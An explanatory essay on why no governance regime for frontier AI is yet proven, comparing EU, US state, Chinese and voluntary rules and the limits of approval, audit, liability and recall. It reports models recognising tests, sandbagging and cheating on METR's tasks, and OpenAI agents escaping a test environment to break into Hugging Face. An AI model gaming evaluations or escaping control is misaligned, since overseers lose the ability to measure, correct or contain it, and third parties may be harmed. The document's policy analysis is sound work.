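# Why no governance regime for very powerful AI has yet been proven in practice

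## What would a proven governance regime be, and which rules exist now?

Very powerful AI, also called frontier AI, means general-purpose AI systems at least as capable as the most capable now available. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. The same system may write a contract, fix a computer program and answer chemistry questions. This breadth makes such systems useful, but it also causes much of the worry about them. People can use them for fraud, cyberattacks or the design of biological weapons, and the systems may malfunction in ways their developers cannot control.

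A governance regime is a set of rules and the bodies that monitor, verify and enforce compliance with them. Several now apply to frontier AI. The European Union has imposed legal duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026, and those in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. Most leading developers also publish safety policies. None of these regimes yet has a record showing that it prevents serious harm under real conditions.

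### Three meanings of "the rule works"

Someone who says a rule works may mean that it is in force, that people obey it, or that less harm occurs than would have occurred without it. People debating AI often use one of these claims in place of another, although the evidence for each is quite different.

An invented example shows the difference. In January, a town introduces a speed limit of 30 kilometres an hour on a street where cars used to travel at about 50 and ten people were injured each year. In March, the police time 1,000 cars and find that 950 keep to the limit. By December, the hospital has counted six injuries instead of ten, and the mayor credits the limit. But a bypass also opened in January, and traffic on the street fell by 40 per cent. If the risk per car had stayed the same, the town should have expected six injuries anyway.

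To tell whether the limit reduced injuries, the town has to estimate what would have happened without it. It could compare the street with a similar one that lost the same share of its traffic but kept the old limit. If injuries fell just as far there, the new limit probably made little difference. The benefit of a rule is H₀ − H₁, where H₀ is the harm without the rule and H₁ is the harm with it. On a street that has the limit, the town can count only H₁.

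Whether drivers obey a speed limit doesn't show whether it makes the street safer. If most injuries happen at a junction where drivers turn slowly without looking, full compliance with the limit won't reduce those injuries. And if every driver slows from 50 to 40 but still exceeds the limit, nobody complies, yet the street is safer because slower cars stop sooner.

The police timings are compliance evidence, meaning evidence that the regulated party did what the rule requires. A sound comparison of injuries with and without the limit is outcome evidence, meaning evidence that harm is lower than it would have been without the rule. Only outcome evidence makes a regime proven. An unproven regime lacks this evidence, but it may still be doing a great deal of good.

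The same distinctions apply to AI. Suppose a law requires a developer to publish a safety framework, a document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The published document is compliance evidence for the duty to publish. An outside examiner's finding that the developer had carried out the tests it promised would be better compliance evidence. Neither would establish that dangerous releases, break-ins or thefts of models had become rarer than they would have been without the law.

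### Why the present regimes count as unproven

These rules are unproven partly because they are new. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). California's law, SB 53, is eleven months old. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), so their enforcement cannot yet have prevented anything. In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, told a conference that it was too soon to judge its effectiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

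The age of these rules is only part of the explanation, because the methods they depend on are also unsettled. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable safety testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and more often exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. A rule that ties safeguards to test results has the same weakness, even if the developer follows it exactly. In a foreword to the same report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls the world's risk management frameworks "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps". That is his judgement rather than a finding of the scientific writing team, but his government was about to host the next international summit on AI.

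It seems unfair to legislators to demand outcome evidence from a new law in its first year, but a government that has to decide now how far to rely on the law still lacks that evidence. Time alone will not supply it. A town that never counts injuries will not learn whether its speed limit prevents them, even after ten years. Lawmakers have to choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting while the risk may grow, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma.

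### Whom the rules cover: compute and revenue

California and New York use two numbers to decide which companies they regulate. The first is the amount of computation used to train a model. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broad model that people can adapt to many uses) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. A chip that performed 10^15 operations per second would need roughly 3,200 years to reach that threshold, and 100,000 such chips working together would need about twelve days. Anyone who trains or begins to train a frontier model is a "frontier developer".

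The other threshold is revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A frontier developer that exceeds it, counting its affiliates' revenue, is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties. New York adopted the same two figures. Its count of operations includes those used for the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material changes, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

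A compute threshold is practical because a developer can calculate a model's training compute from its own plans, before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. But training compute is only a proxy for capability, and it may be becoming less accurate. Bengio and colleagues attribute some recent progress to techniques that let a model use more computing power while it produces an answer. This computation happens after training, so it does not count towards a training threshold. Two models with the same training compute may therefore differ considerably in what they can do.

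The revenue test leaves a different gap. A young company that trained an enormous model with investors' money and had almost no revenue would be a frontier developer but not a large one. California would require it to publish a transparency report and report safety incidents. It would not have to publish a safety framework or send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of the model, even though the model might be as dangerous as a large developer's.

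Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The presumption applies regardless of the developer's revenue.

### The main regimes in December 2026

*قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (Arab48, 2026) describes two layers of EU rules for general-purpose models. All providers must prepare technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training material. Providers of systemic-risk models must also use adversarial testing to find weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against intruders. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate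 models itself and restrict their access to the market. The table lists the EU's rules alongside the American state laws, the voluntary commitments and China's rules, the last of which apply mainly to services offered to the public.

| Regime | Who is covered | Main duties | Who verifies, and penalty | Date of effect | Enforcement so far | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers on the EU market; more duties for systemic-risk models | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary; for systemic risk also testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Commission and its AI Office; fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | Requests for information | Arab48; Stan |
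| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral | Chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security | Voluntary means of showing compliance with the Act | Published 10 July 2025 | Through the Act | Arab48 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; more duties for large ones | Transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower channels; for large developers also a framework and risk summaries | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | Suit against OpenAI in November 2026, on claims of unfair competition and public nuisance | National Law Review |
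| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers; more duties for large ones | Close to California's; incident reports within 72 hours, and registration for large developers | New state office; up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 | Registration open | National Law Review; The Paypers |
| Illinois SB 315 | AI developers, under rules similar to California's | Similar to California's | Independent audits of compliance | Start of 2027 | Not yet in force | The Paypers |
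| China, Interim Measures for generative AI | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Content and data rules; security assessment and algorithm filing for services able to sway public opinion | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies; penalties mainly under existing data and security laws | 15 August 2023 | Registration of services | Text of the Measures |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, external auditor, board committee | Voluntary; no legal penalty | Signed 29 September 2026 | No legal means | Associated Press; NDTV Profit |
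| Company safety frameworks | Each company that adopts one; 12 published or updated theirs in 2025 | Whatever the company sets for itself | Chiefly the company, unless a law adds a check | On adoption | Internal | Bengio and colleagues |

On paper, the Commission has unusually direct means of checking what providers say about their models. The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August, when it sent formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, said that the EU had sufficient tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. Her officials were still reviewing replies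 from more than 30 companies at the time, Arab48 reports. Her claim was about the powers that exist, and the replies alone are not enough to establish whether those powers reduce harm.

Under the European rules, releasing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer from the systemic-risk duties. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have a transitional period, so a company's new model may be under the full duties while an older one is not yet subject to them. The EU's widely reported postponement of 2026 mainly concerns another part of the Act. Legal 500 explains that the EU moved the duties for "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. A ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images began on 2 December 2026, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated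 nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports, but it is also separate from the general-purpose duties.

SB 53 relies more heavily on what developers disclose. A large developer writes its own framework, publishes it and reviews it at least once a year. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies, it also sends the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. The state can penalise a large developer that fails to publish, makes materially false statements about its compliance or does not report an incident. The law also protects employees who speak up about something wrong. It does not require an outside audit. Broadband Breakfast reports that SB 53 left out the audit provisions of Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Wiener predicted that the provisions might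 return under the next governor.

New York copied much of this. The two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York mostly added institutions. Its law lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office, called DIGIT, opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a new centre at Binghamton University will test advanced systems independently and help the office review companies' frameworks.

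If the centre gets adequate access to the models, New York may be able to check claims that California has to accept or pursue through its Attorney General. But for now, even the 72-hour reporting deadline depends on the company noticing an incident. The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that make this reasonable to believe, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Members of the public will be able to report suspected incidents to DIGIT, but this helps only with incidents that are visible from outside the company.

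The maximum penalties differ more than the duties do. California's and New York's "large" category begins at $500 million in annual revenue. For a company of that size, the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, while the EU's 3 per cent maximum would be $15 million. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the SB 53 maximum is still $1 million per violation, but the EU maximum rises to $1.5 billion. Large fines may well encourage compliance, but they cannot make up for a rule that requires the wrong precautions.

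China's 2023 measures apply to services that reach the public and can influence opinion, regardless of training compute or revenue. The separate AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, offers non-binding guidance on a broader set of AI risks. Registration with the Chinese authorities shows that a provider has completed the required procedure, but, like a published framework in California, it is limited evidence about severe frontier risks.

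The White House Accord is looser still. NDTV Profit describes its commitments as voluntary and legally unenforceable (*'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). Its terms include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the executives' September meeting with the president as an endorsement of industry self-regulation over government oversight. An external auditor could still produce good compliance evidence if the companies gave it access and let it publish its findings.

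Some voluntary practices are also becoming legal duties. A safety framework that a company once wrote by choice becomes a legal obligation when the company falls under SB 53, although the company still chooses most of the content. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers. These recommendations add no duties yet.

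### California's suit against OpenAI

The most important enforcement step since October was a lawsuit that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November. It concerns events that include a July incident in which the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. SB 53 was in force at the time of the incident, but the two claims described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) are violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. The state wants court orders against the company, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500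 from each defendant for each violation it proves.

The dispute also bears on how much a regulator can learn. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Bonta's office says the full extent of the problem remains unknown because the company has not answered its detailed questions (L.A. Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*). OpenAI's spokesperson, however, told CBS News that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what happened, had engaged constructively with the Attorney General, and was being singled out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

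According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. The figure cannot show whether SB 53 made such events rarer or only made the company more likely to record them, because it comes with neither the number of test runs nor a comparable count from before the law or from a developer outside its reach. The court has not yet ruled on either of the state's claims.

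## Why do the usual tools of regulation fit very capable AI badly?

Governments control dangerous products mainly through approval before release, technical standards, inspection and audit, liability after harm, and recall. Approval works only if people use the same product that passed the tests. Standards require a measurable hazard, and inspectors need access to the same information as the company. Liability requires a known cause and a defendant who can pay, and a recall has to reach the product before the damage is permanent. Very capable AI fails to meet many of these conditions, though some of these failures are easier to fix than others.

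### Approval before release

Under approval regulation, a company cannot sell a product until a regulator has examined the evidence of its safety and agreed to the sale. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for regulating frontier AI this way, uses American aviation as its model. A manufacturer brings an aircraft design to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the two agree on a set of tests that would show the aircraft is safe. The manufacturer tests prototypes on the ground and in the air, and FAA pilots make their own flights to check the results. If the agency is satisfied, the manufacturer may build and sell aircraft of that design. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows a similar sequence for medicines, with laboratory studies of dose and toxicity, clinical trials on thousands of patients and a review that takes six to ten months.

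This method is attractive because the company, which knows most about the product, has to produce the evidence. *Certified Safe* argues that the method suits frontier AI in some respects. Few companies can afford to train the largest models, and they train them in much the same way. A developer that deceived the regulator would also risk a slower review of its next model, which is a serious threat when each model is soon overtaken.

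American law has not gone this far. The state laws rely on disclosure and reporting instead, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. In July, the White House was close to completing a framework for evaluating models before release, but it was voluntary, according to Hess's *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026). Hess adds that the review process and the definition of a frontier model were still unclear, and that some doubted whether the framework was really voluntary.

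A regulator approving an AI system would first have to define what it was approving, because the developer can retrain the model, connect it to new tools or give it more computing power at any time. An airliner, by contrast, has much the same wings and engines after ten years in service. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes a system that a company assesses in January and then changes every day in February through fine-tuning (further training on selected material) and new software connections. By March its abilities may be substantially different, even though no single change looked important. California and New York let the developer set the criteria for when a changed model needs a new disclosure. The EU's Code of Practice requires an updated report when a model's capabilities change materially, but the provider judges whether they have.

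If a regulator required a fresh approval after every change, a company that alters its system daily would always be waiting for approval. The regulator could instead exempt minor changes, but it would need to know beforehand which changes were minor. *Certified Safe* suggests repeating a representative sample of the tests after fine-tuning. That would catch some problems if the sampled tests were sensitive to whatever had changed.

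The regulator would also need a list of requirements. The FAA's list for transport aircraft contains thousands of detailed conditions. One requires that flight attendants have an emergency way into the pilots' compartment if the pilots become incapacitated. Such a condition exists because people who understood flying anticipated that particular failure. *Certified Safe* ranks writing a comparable list for AI among the hardest problems it examines. People have only a few years of experience with the technology, and a public chatbot, a military system and a freely downloadable model each need a different list. Safeguards that work separately may also fail together in a way that no item on the list describes.

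### The evaluation gap

Even a regulator with a good list of requirements would need tests that showed whether a model met each one, and developing those tests is a scientific problem. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a model's performance in tests before release and its performance in the real world, and they attribute the gap to three causes.

Many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. In a multiple-choice test, a model can often find the right answer by a shortcut that would be useless in practice, so its score is too high. Scores can also be too low. Researchers have observed models performing worse in evaluations than in other settings, a pattern called sandbagging. A regulator looking at a single score may therefore not know whether it is too high or too low.

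Even a sound benchmark result may not predict how a model behaves in use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. A regulator that had approved the original model and then repeated only the benchmarks would have missed the deterioration. In a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark results still gave some answers that were clinically unsafe or ambiguous.

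The last reason is that people use these systems for so many different things. Nobody can write a test for every use, or for every way of phrasing a request. Researchers have found that simply rewording a harmful request can get it past a model's safety training. Medicines can also have unexpected effects after approval, but their trials test a known dose for a known condition, whereas a general-purpose model has no such limits unless someone imposes them.

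Models can also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. The nearest precedent in ordinary regulation is Volkswagen, which, as *Certified Safe* recounts, fitted 11 million vehicles with "defeat devices" that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. The company gave regulators false or incomplete explanations for the discrepancy until August 2015, when an employee defied his supervisors and told regulators about the devices. People at Volkswagen had designed the devices, so someone there could disclose them. But a model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone at the developer intending it, in which case no employee would know of a deliberate deception to report.

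A model that recognises a test is not necessarily hiding something, and Bengio and colleagues caution that behaviour seen in experiments may not carry over to real use. But when a model behaves well in a test, an approval authority must now consider that it may have done so because it recognised the test, and not because it is safe.

### What METR found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, met a related problem in June when it tried to estimate the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of software task at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a human would need, so the time horizon does not show how long the model can run, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between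 a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

GPT-5.6 Sol often succeeded by exploiting faults in the test environment or breaking the rules of the task, which METR calls cheating. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR's estimate therefore depended on how it scored those attempts.

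| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The largest estimate is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and the upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years. Discarding the cheating attempts gave such a wide interval because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a capable model.

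A hypothetical law could require extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. Under METR's usual scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt, since even the top of its confidence interval is below the threshold. If cheating counts as success, its estimated time horizon is more than five times the threshold. If METR discards the cheating attempts, the best estimate is above 50 hours, but the confidence interval extends below it. The model and its answers are the same in each case. The law would have been easy to apply to an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because METR had no such trouble scoring it and estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

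The regulator could write a scoring rule into the law, but it isn't obvious which one. It makes sense to count cheating as failure if the test is meant to show whether a model can do a programmer's job properly. Someone worried about cyberattacks might score cheating differently, since finding and exploiting a hidden fault is part of the danger.

METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. METR based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. So experts can still reach a judgement when their main measurement fails. But a regulator that refused approval on such a judgement would find the refusal harder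 to defend against a company's lawyers than one based on a clear measurement, and some of its evidence would have come from the company.

Good evaluation results can also be hard to interpret. In this evaluation, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was fairly overt, which somewhat reassured it that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. If future models showed much less bad behaviour, METR could become more concerned, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. Most approval systems treat a cleaner test record as better evidence of safety, but for these models that inference needs support from other evidence.

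### Models that never reach the market

Approval at release also comes too late for some risks. Developers use their own models to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. Kwon and Casper use the term internal deployment for systems that do real work only inside the organisation that made them. Internal versions often have fewer safeguards than public ones. Some comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. Some can change the company's code or start new training runs. July's breach of Hugging Face began in a test inside OpenAI, before there was a release for a regulator to approve.

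In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* argued that companies would deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and that governance of this use appeared to be absent. California's and New York's laws now require large developers to explain how they assess the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents human oversight. But both laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so developers don't have to publish a transparency report for a model they use only internally. They must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, though neither law defines "extensively".

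The EU's position is more favourable to oversight but less certain. Kwon and Casper read the AI Act as covering most internal use, because it applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use. That reading is untested, and even if it is right, a provider must submit the detailed report on a model's capabilities only when it places the model on the market. For a system used only internally, the regulator mainly receives the company's general description of its safety procedures. The proposed US federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act has a wider gap, because its ban on deploying a model without complying takes effect only when the model leaves the developer's custody.

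Regulators could start earlier. *Certified Safe* proposes that companies obtain permission before they train a very large model, and describes secret training as fairly easy to detect because only a few data centres can do it. It expresses much less confidence about detecting secret use of a model that already exists. A trained model is essentially a file, so a company could copy it after an approved training run and use the copy without telling anyone.

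### Technical standards

A technical standard specifies how to build or test a product, so that manufacturers and inspectors apply the same measure. It works best where engineers can express the hazard as a number. According to *Certified Safe*, the FAA limits expected casualties from debris, toxic release and blast to 0.0001 per commercial space launch, or one per 10,000 launches. Engineers can calculate this because they know what the rocket contains, where it will fly and roughly how many people live below.

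According to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Regulators of medicines can estimate risks from decades of recorded injuries, but the severe harms that worry governments about AI have mostly not happened, so there is little data from which to calculate their probability.

Standards for AI can therefore specify good procedure more easily than an acceptable level of danger. The EU's AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but the state of the art is rather weak. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that comparisons of how often attacks defeat different models' safeguards frequently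 rest on mismatched or invalid measurements. *Certified Safe* observes that models reach the top of nearly all benchmarks within a few years, after which the scores no longer distinguish one model from another. A standard that names a particular test may therefore remain in force long after the test has stopped being informative.

Some researchers suggest a less precise rule requiring developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Other dangerous industries use this approach, and it avoids false precision. But it still needs a limit above which a risk is unacceptable no matter how much effort went into reducing it, and the regulator has to decide whether a model's risk exceeds that limit.

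Standards fit better where a developer's work resembles ordinary engineering. For example, an outside specialist can try to break into the computers that store a model and report whether the attempt succeeded. A standard for record-keeping or restricted access to a model's files could be enforced today. It might prevent some thefts, though *Certified Safe* cites RAND research suggesting that even large security investments may not stop the most capable states. Such a standard would not make a model less dangerous in the hands of its legitimate users.

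### Inspection and audit

A food inspector can walk through a factory, read its cleaning records and send a sample to a laboratory, but an inspector of a frontier AI developer depends much more on the company's cooperation. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during training and how the model performed in internal tests, and outsiders often do not. Bengio and colleagues call this information asymmetry, and they accept that companies have some legitimate reasons for it, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping models secure. A university also can't check a developer's claims by rebuilding the model, since training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

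Vishwarupe and colleagues report that developers scored an average of 40 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures what they disclose. They also examine Anthropic's unusually open disclosures about its Claude Mythos Preview model. The company published a technical report and a risk assessment in April 2026, and outside bodies including the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated the model. But important parts of the risk assessment were redacted, and independent researchers could not reproduce the main safety claims.

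Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed test of whether a model can help build a weapon may itself help someone build one. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that a confidential panel should examine such material, and that a developer should not be able to use material withheld even from the panel to claim that a model is below a danger threshold. They wrote this rule for papers at NeurIPS, a scientific conference, but a government could apply the same principle to safety reports.

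METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much access a developer can grant voluntarily, and the limits of that arrangement. OpenAI let METR see the model's raw chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before giving an answer, and shared information about internal incidents. In return, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR states that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions. But it also notes that OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it cautions the public against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

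A law could remove that veto, but the regulator might still not know which systems to inspect, as Kwon and Casper explain. A regulator usually establishes that a rule covers a company before demanding its documents. With an internal system, the facts needed to establish coverage, such as the model's training compute and abilities, are in those documents. New York's register of large developers will help identify the companies but does not list their internal systems. The regular summaries of internal risks that both states require do not include the underlying test data. By contrast, the American nuclear regulator has inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

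*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that frontier AI developers' work can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. This is plausible for much of an auditor's work. An auditor with sufficient access could establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, restricted access to its models and investigated its incidents. The main obstacles to these checks are legal and commercial, and legislators can change the law.

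A draft federal bill that Anthropic has circulated would have independent evaluators from a government register examine developers and report an imminent threat within 72 hours, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The companies could pay the evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the findings. Such access would make audit much stronger, and audit is probably the easiest of the five tools to repair. But the auditor would still be using the tests described above, and confirming that a company ran a test correctly doesn't make the test a better predictor of harm.

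### Liability after harm

Liability has an important advantage over the other tools, because no official has to foresee the danger. The responsible party has to pay after someone is harmed, and companies that expect to pay for the damage they cause have a reason to prevent it.

Under liability law, an injured party must first show who caused the harm. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, partly because responsibility is spread among several parties. If a criminal uses a coding assistant to write software that shuts down a hospital, one company may have trained the model, another built the assistant and a third sold access to it. Each can blame the others or the criminal. To show that a particular decision during training made the attack possible, the hospital would need records that only the developer has, and even with those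 records, researchers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. Agents that act with little human supervision lengthen the chain of responsibility further.

The defendant must also be able to pay. If a company with assets of $10 billion caused $500 billion of damage, its victims could recover at most 2 per cent of their losses from it. This limit also weakens the company's incentive to prevent the worst disasters, because once the possible damage exceeds everything it owns, a disaster ten times worse would cost it no more. Liability is therefore weakest for the largest harms, which are the ones that frontier AI laws chiefly aim to prevent. The problem is greater with a small developer, or with a group that gives its model away and has hardly any money.

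### Recall

A recall removes a dangerous product from use. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent. It had checked the medicine's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. According to *Certified Safe*, the FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the shipments. They recovered the remaining 234 gallons, but more than 100 people had already died. The recall limited the deaths because the medicine existed in a fixed quantity, in places the inspectors could trace.

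Recall can be easier when a model runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can block access for everyone at once. Something close to this happened in June 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic proposes courts block dangerous AI models* reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on national security grounds. Access then stopped on 12 June and resumed on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News. The episode shows that a government can get a hosted model out of use quickly, but not that doing so prevented any harm.

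Hospitals, banks and schools may all rely on applications built on the same few models, so switching one off would interrupt many services unrelated to the problem that prompted the shutdown. UA.News reports that Anthropic, in an October letter to California's governor, opposed compulsory "kill switches" that would stop a whole system. It preferred shutting down the misbehaving agent or cutting off a particular customer. That would be less disruptive, provided the company could tell which agent or customer was responsible.

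Anthropic's draft federal bill would allow a judge to suspend a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. This high threshold would protect companies, including Anthropic, from arbitrary shutdowns. But the government would have to prove an imminent danger before the harm occurred, often with the same unreliable evaluations that make approval difficult. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that President Trump's administration has so far rejected calls for more oversight.

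Open-weight models cannot be recalled. Their developers publish the parameters, the numbers produced by training that determine how a model behaves, and anyone can download them. If someone later discovered a dangerous ability, the developer could take down the download page, but users could still run their copies on their own machines, remove the safeguards and make more copies. A stolen model presents the same problem, because whoever has the file can use the model almost as if they had trained it.

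Some open-weight models may still be safe enough to publish. Bengio and colleagues note that open releases may help more researchers study highly capable models, which would reduce the information asymmetry that hampers audits. But a mistake cannot be corrected after publication, and the company or regulator that decides whether to release a model has only the evaluations described above to rely on.

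### National borders

A national rule can also do little on its own about open-weight models, because people can download a banned model from a server abroad. Hosted systems pose a similar problem, since the people they harm may live in a different country from the developer. New York's law covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and the EU's covers providers on its market. These laws give regulators substantial power over companies that want customers in New York or the EU, but none over a developer that wants neither market or a criminal using a copied model elsewhere.

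Most governments have few developers of their own to regulate. Bengio and colleagues cite figures showing that American organisations produced 64.5 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024 and Chinese organisations another 24.2 per cent. Other countries can restrict sales, but they depend heavily on American and Chinese rules to govern development. A company may also move its work somewhere with looser rules. International agreements could close some of these gaps, but negotiations can be slow, and countries would have to give up some freedom to experiment with their own rules.

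### What existing law already covers

A common reply is that existing law already covers AI. Companies that develop or use it are subject to tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm), contract law and criminal law. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts expect liability to be essential to protecting people whom AI systems injure. Sector regulators also have powers. The FDA uses a modified version of its approval process for medical devices and software, so calling a diagnostic program AI does not necessarily exempt it from review.

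Officials can act against AI companies under general laws, including consumer law, without waiting for a special AI statute. According to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, the Federal Trade Commission is reportedly investigating OpenAI over the loss of control that led to the Hugging Face breach. California's suit against the company also rests on general laws, though the outcome of both actions is uncertain.

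The reply is strongest where a system has a definite use and the victim can identify what went wrong. If a diagnostic program misses tumours, a regulator can discover this by testing it on scans whose correct diagnosis is known, without knowing everything the underlying model can do. If a company lies about what its chatbot can do, a court can compare the advertisement with the product. In these cases the hazard is measurable, the defendant is known, and the company can usually afford the damages. Many everyday AI harms are of this kind, and existing agencies may well handle them better than a new one would.

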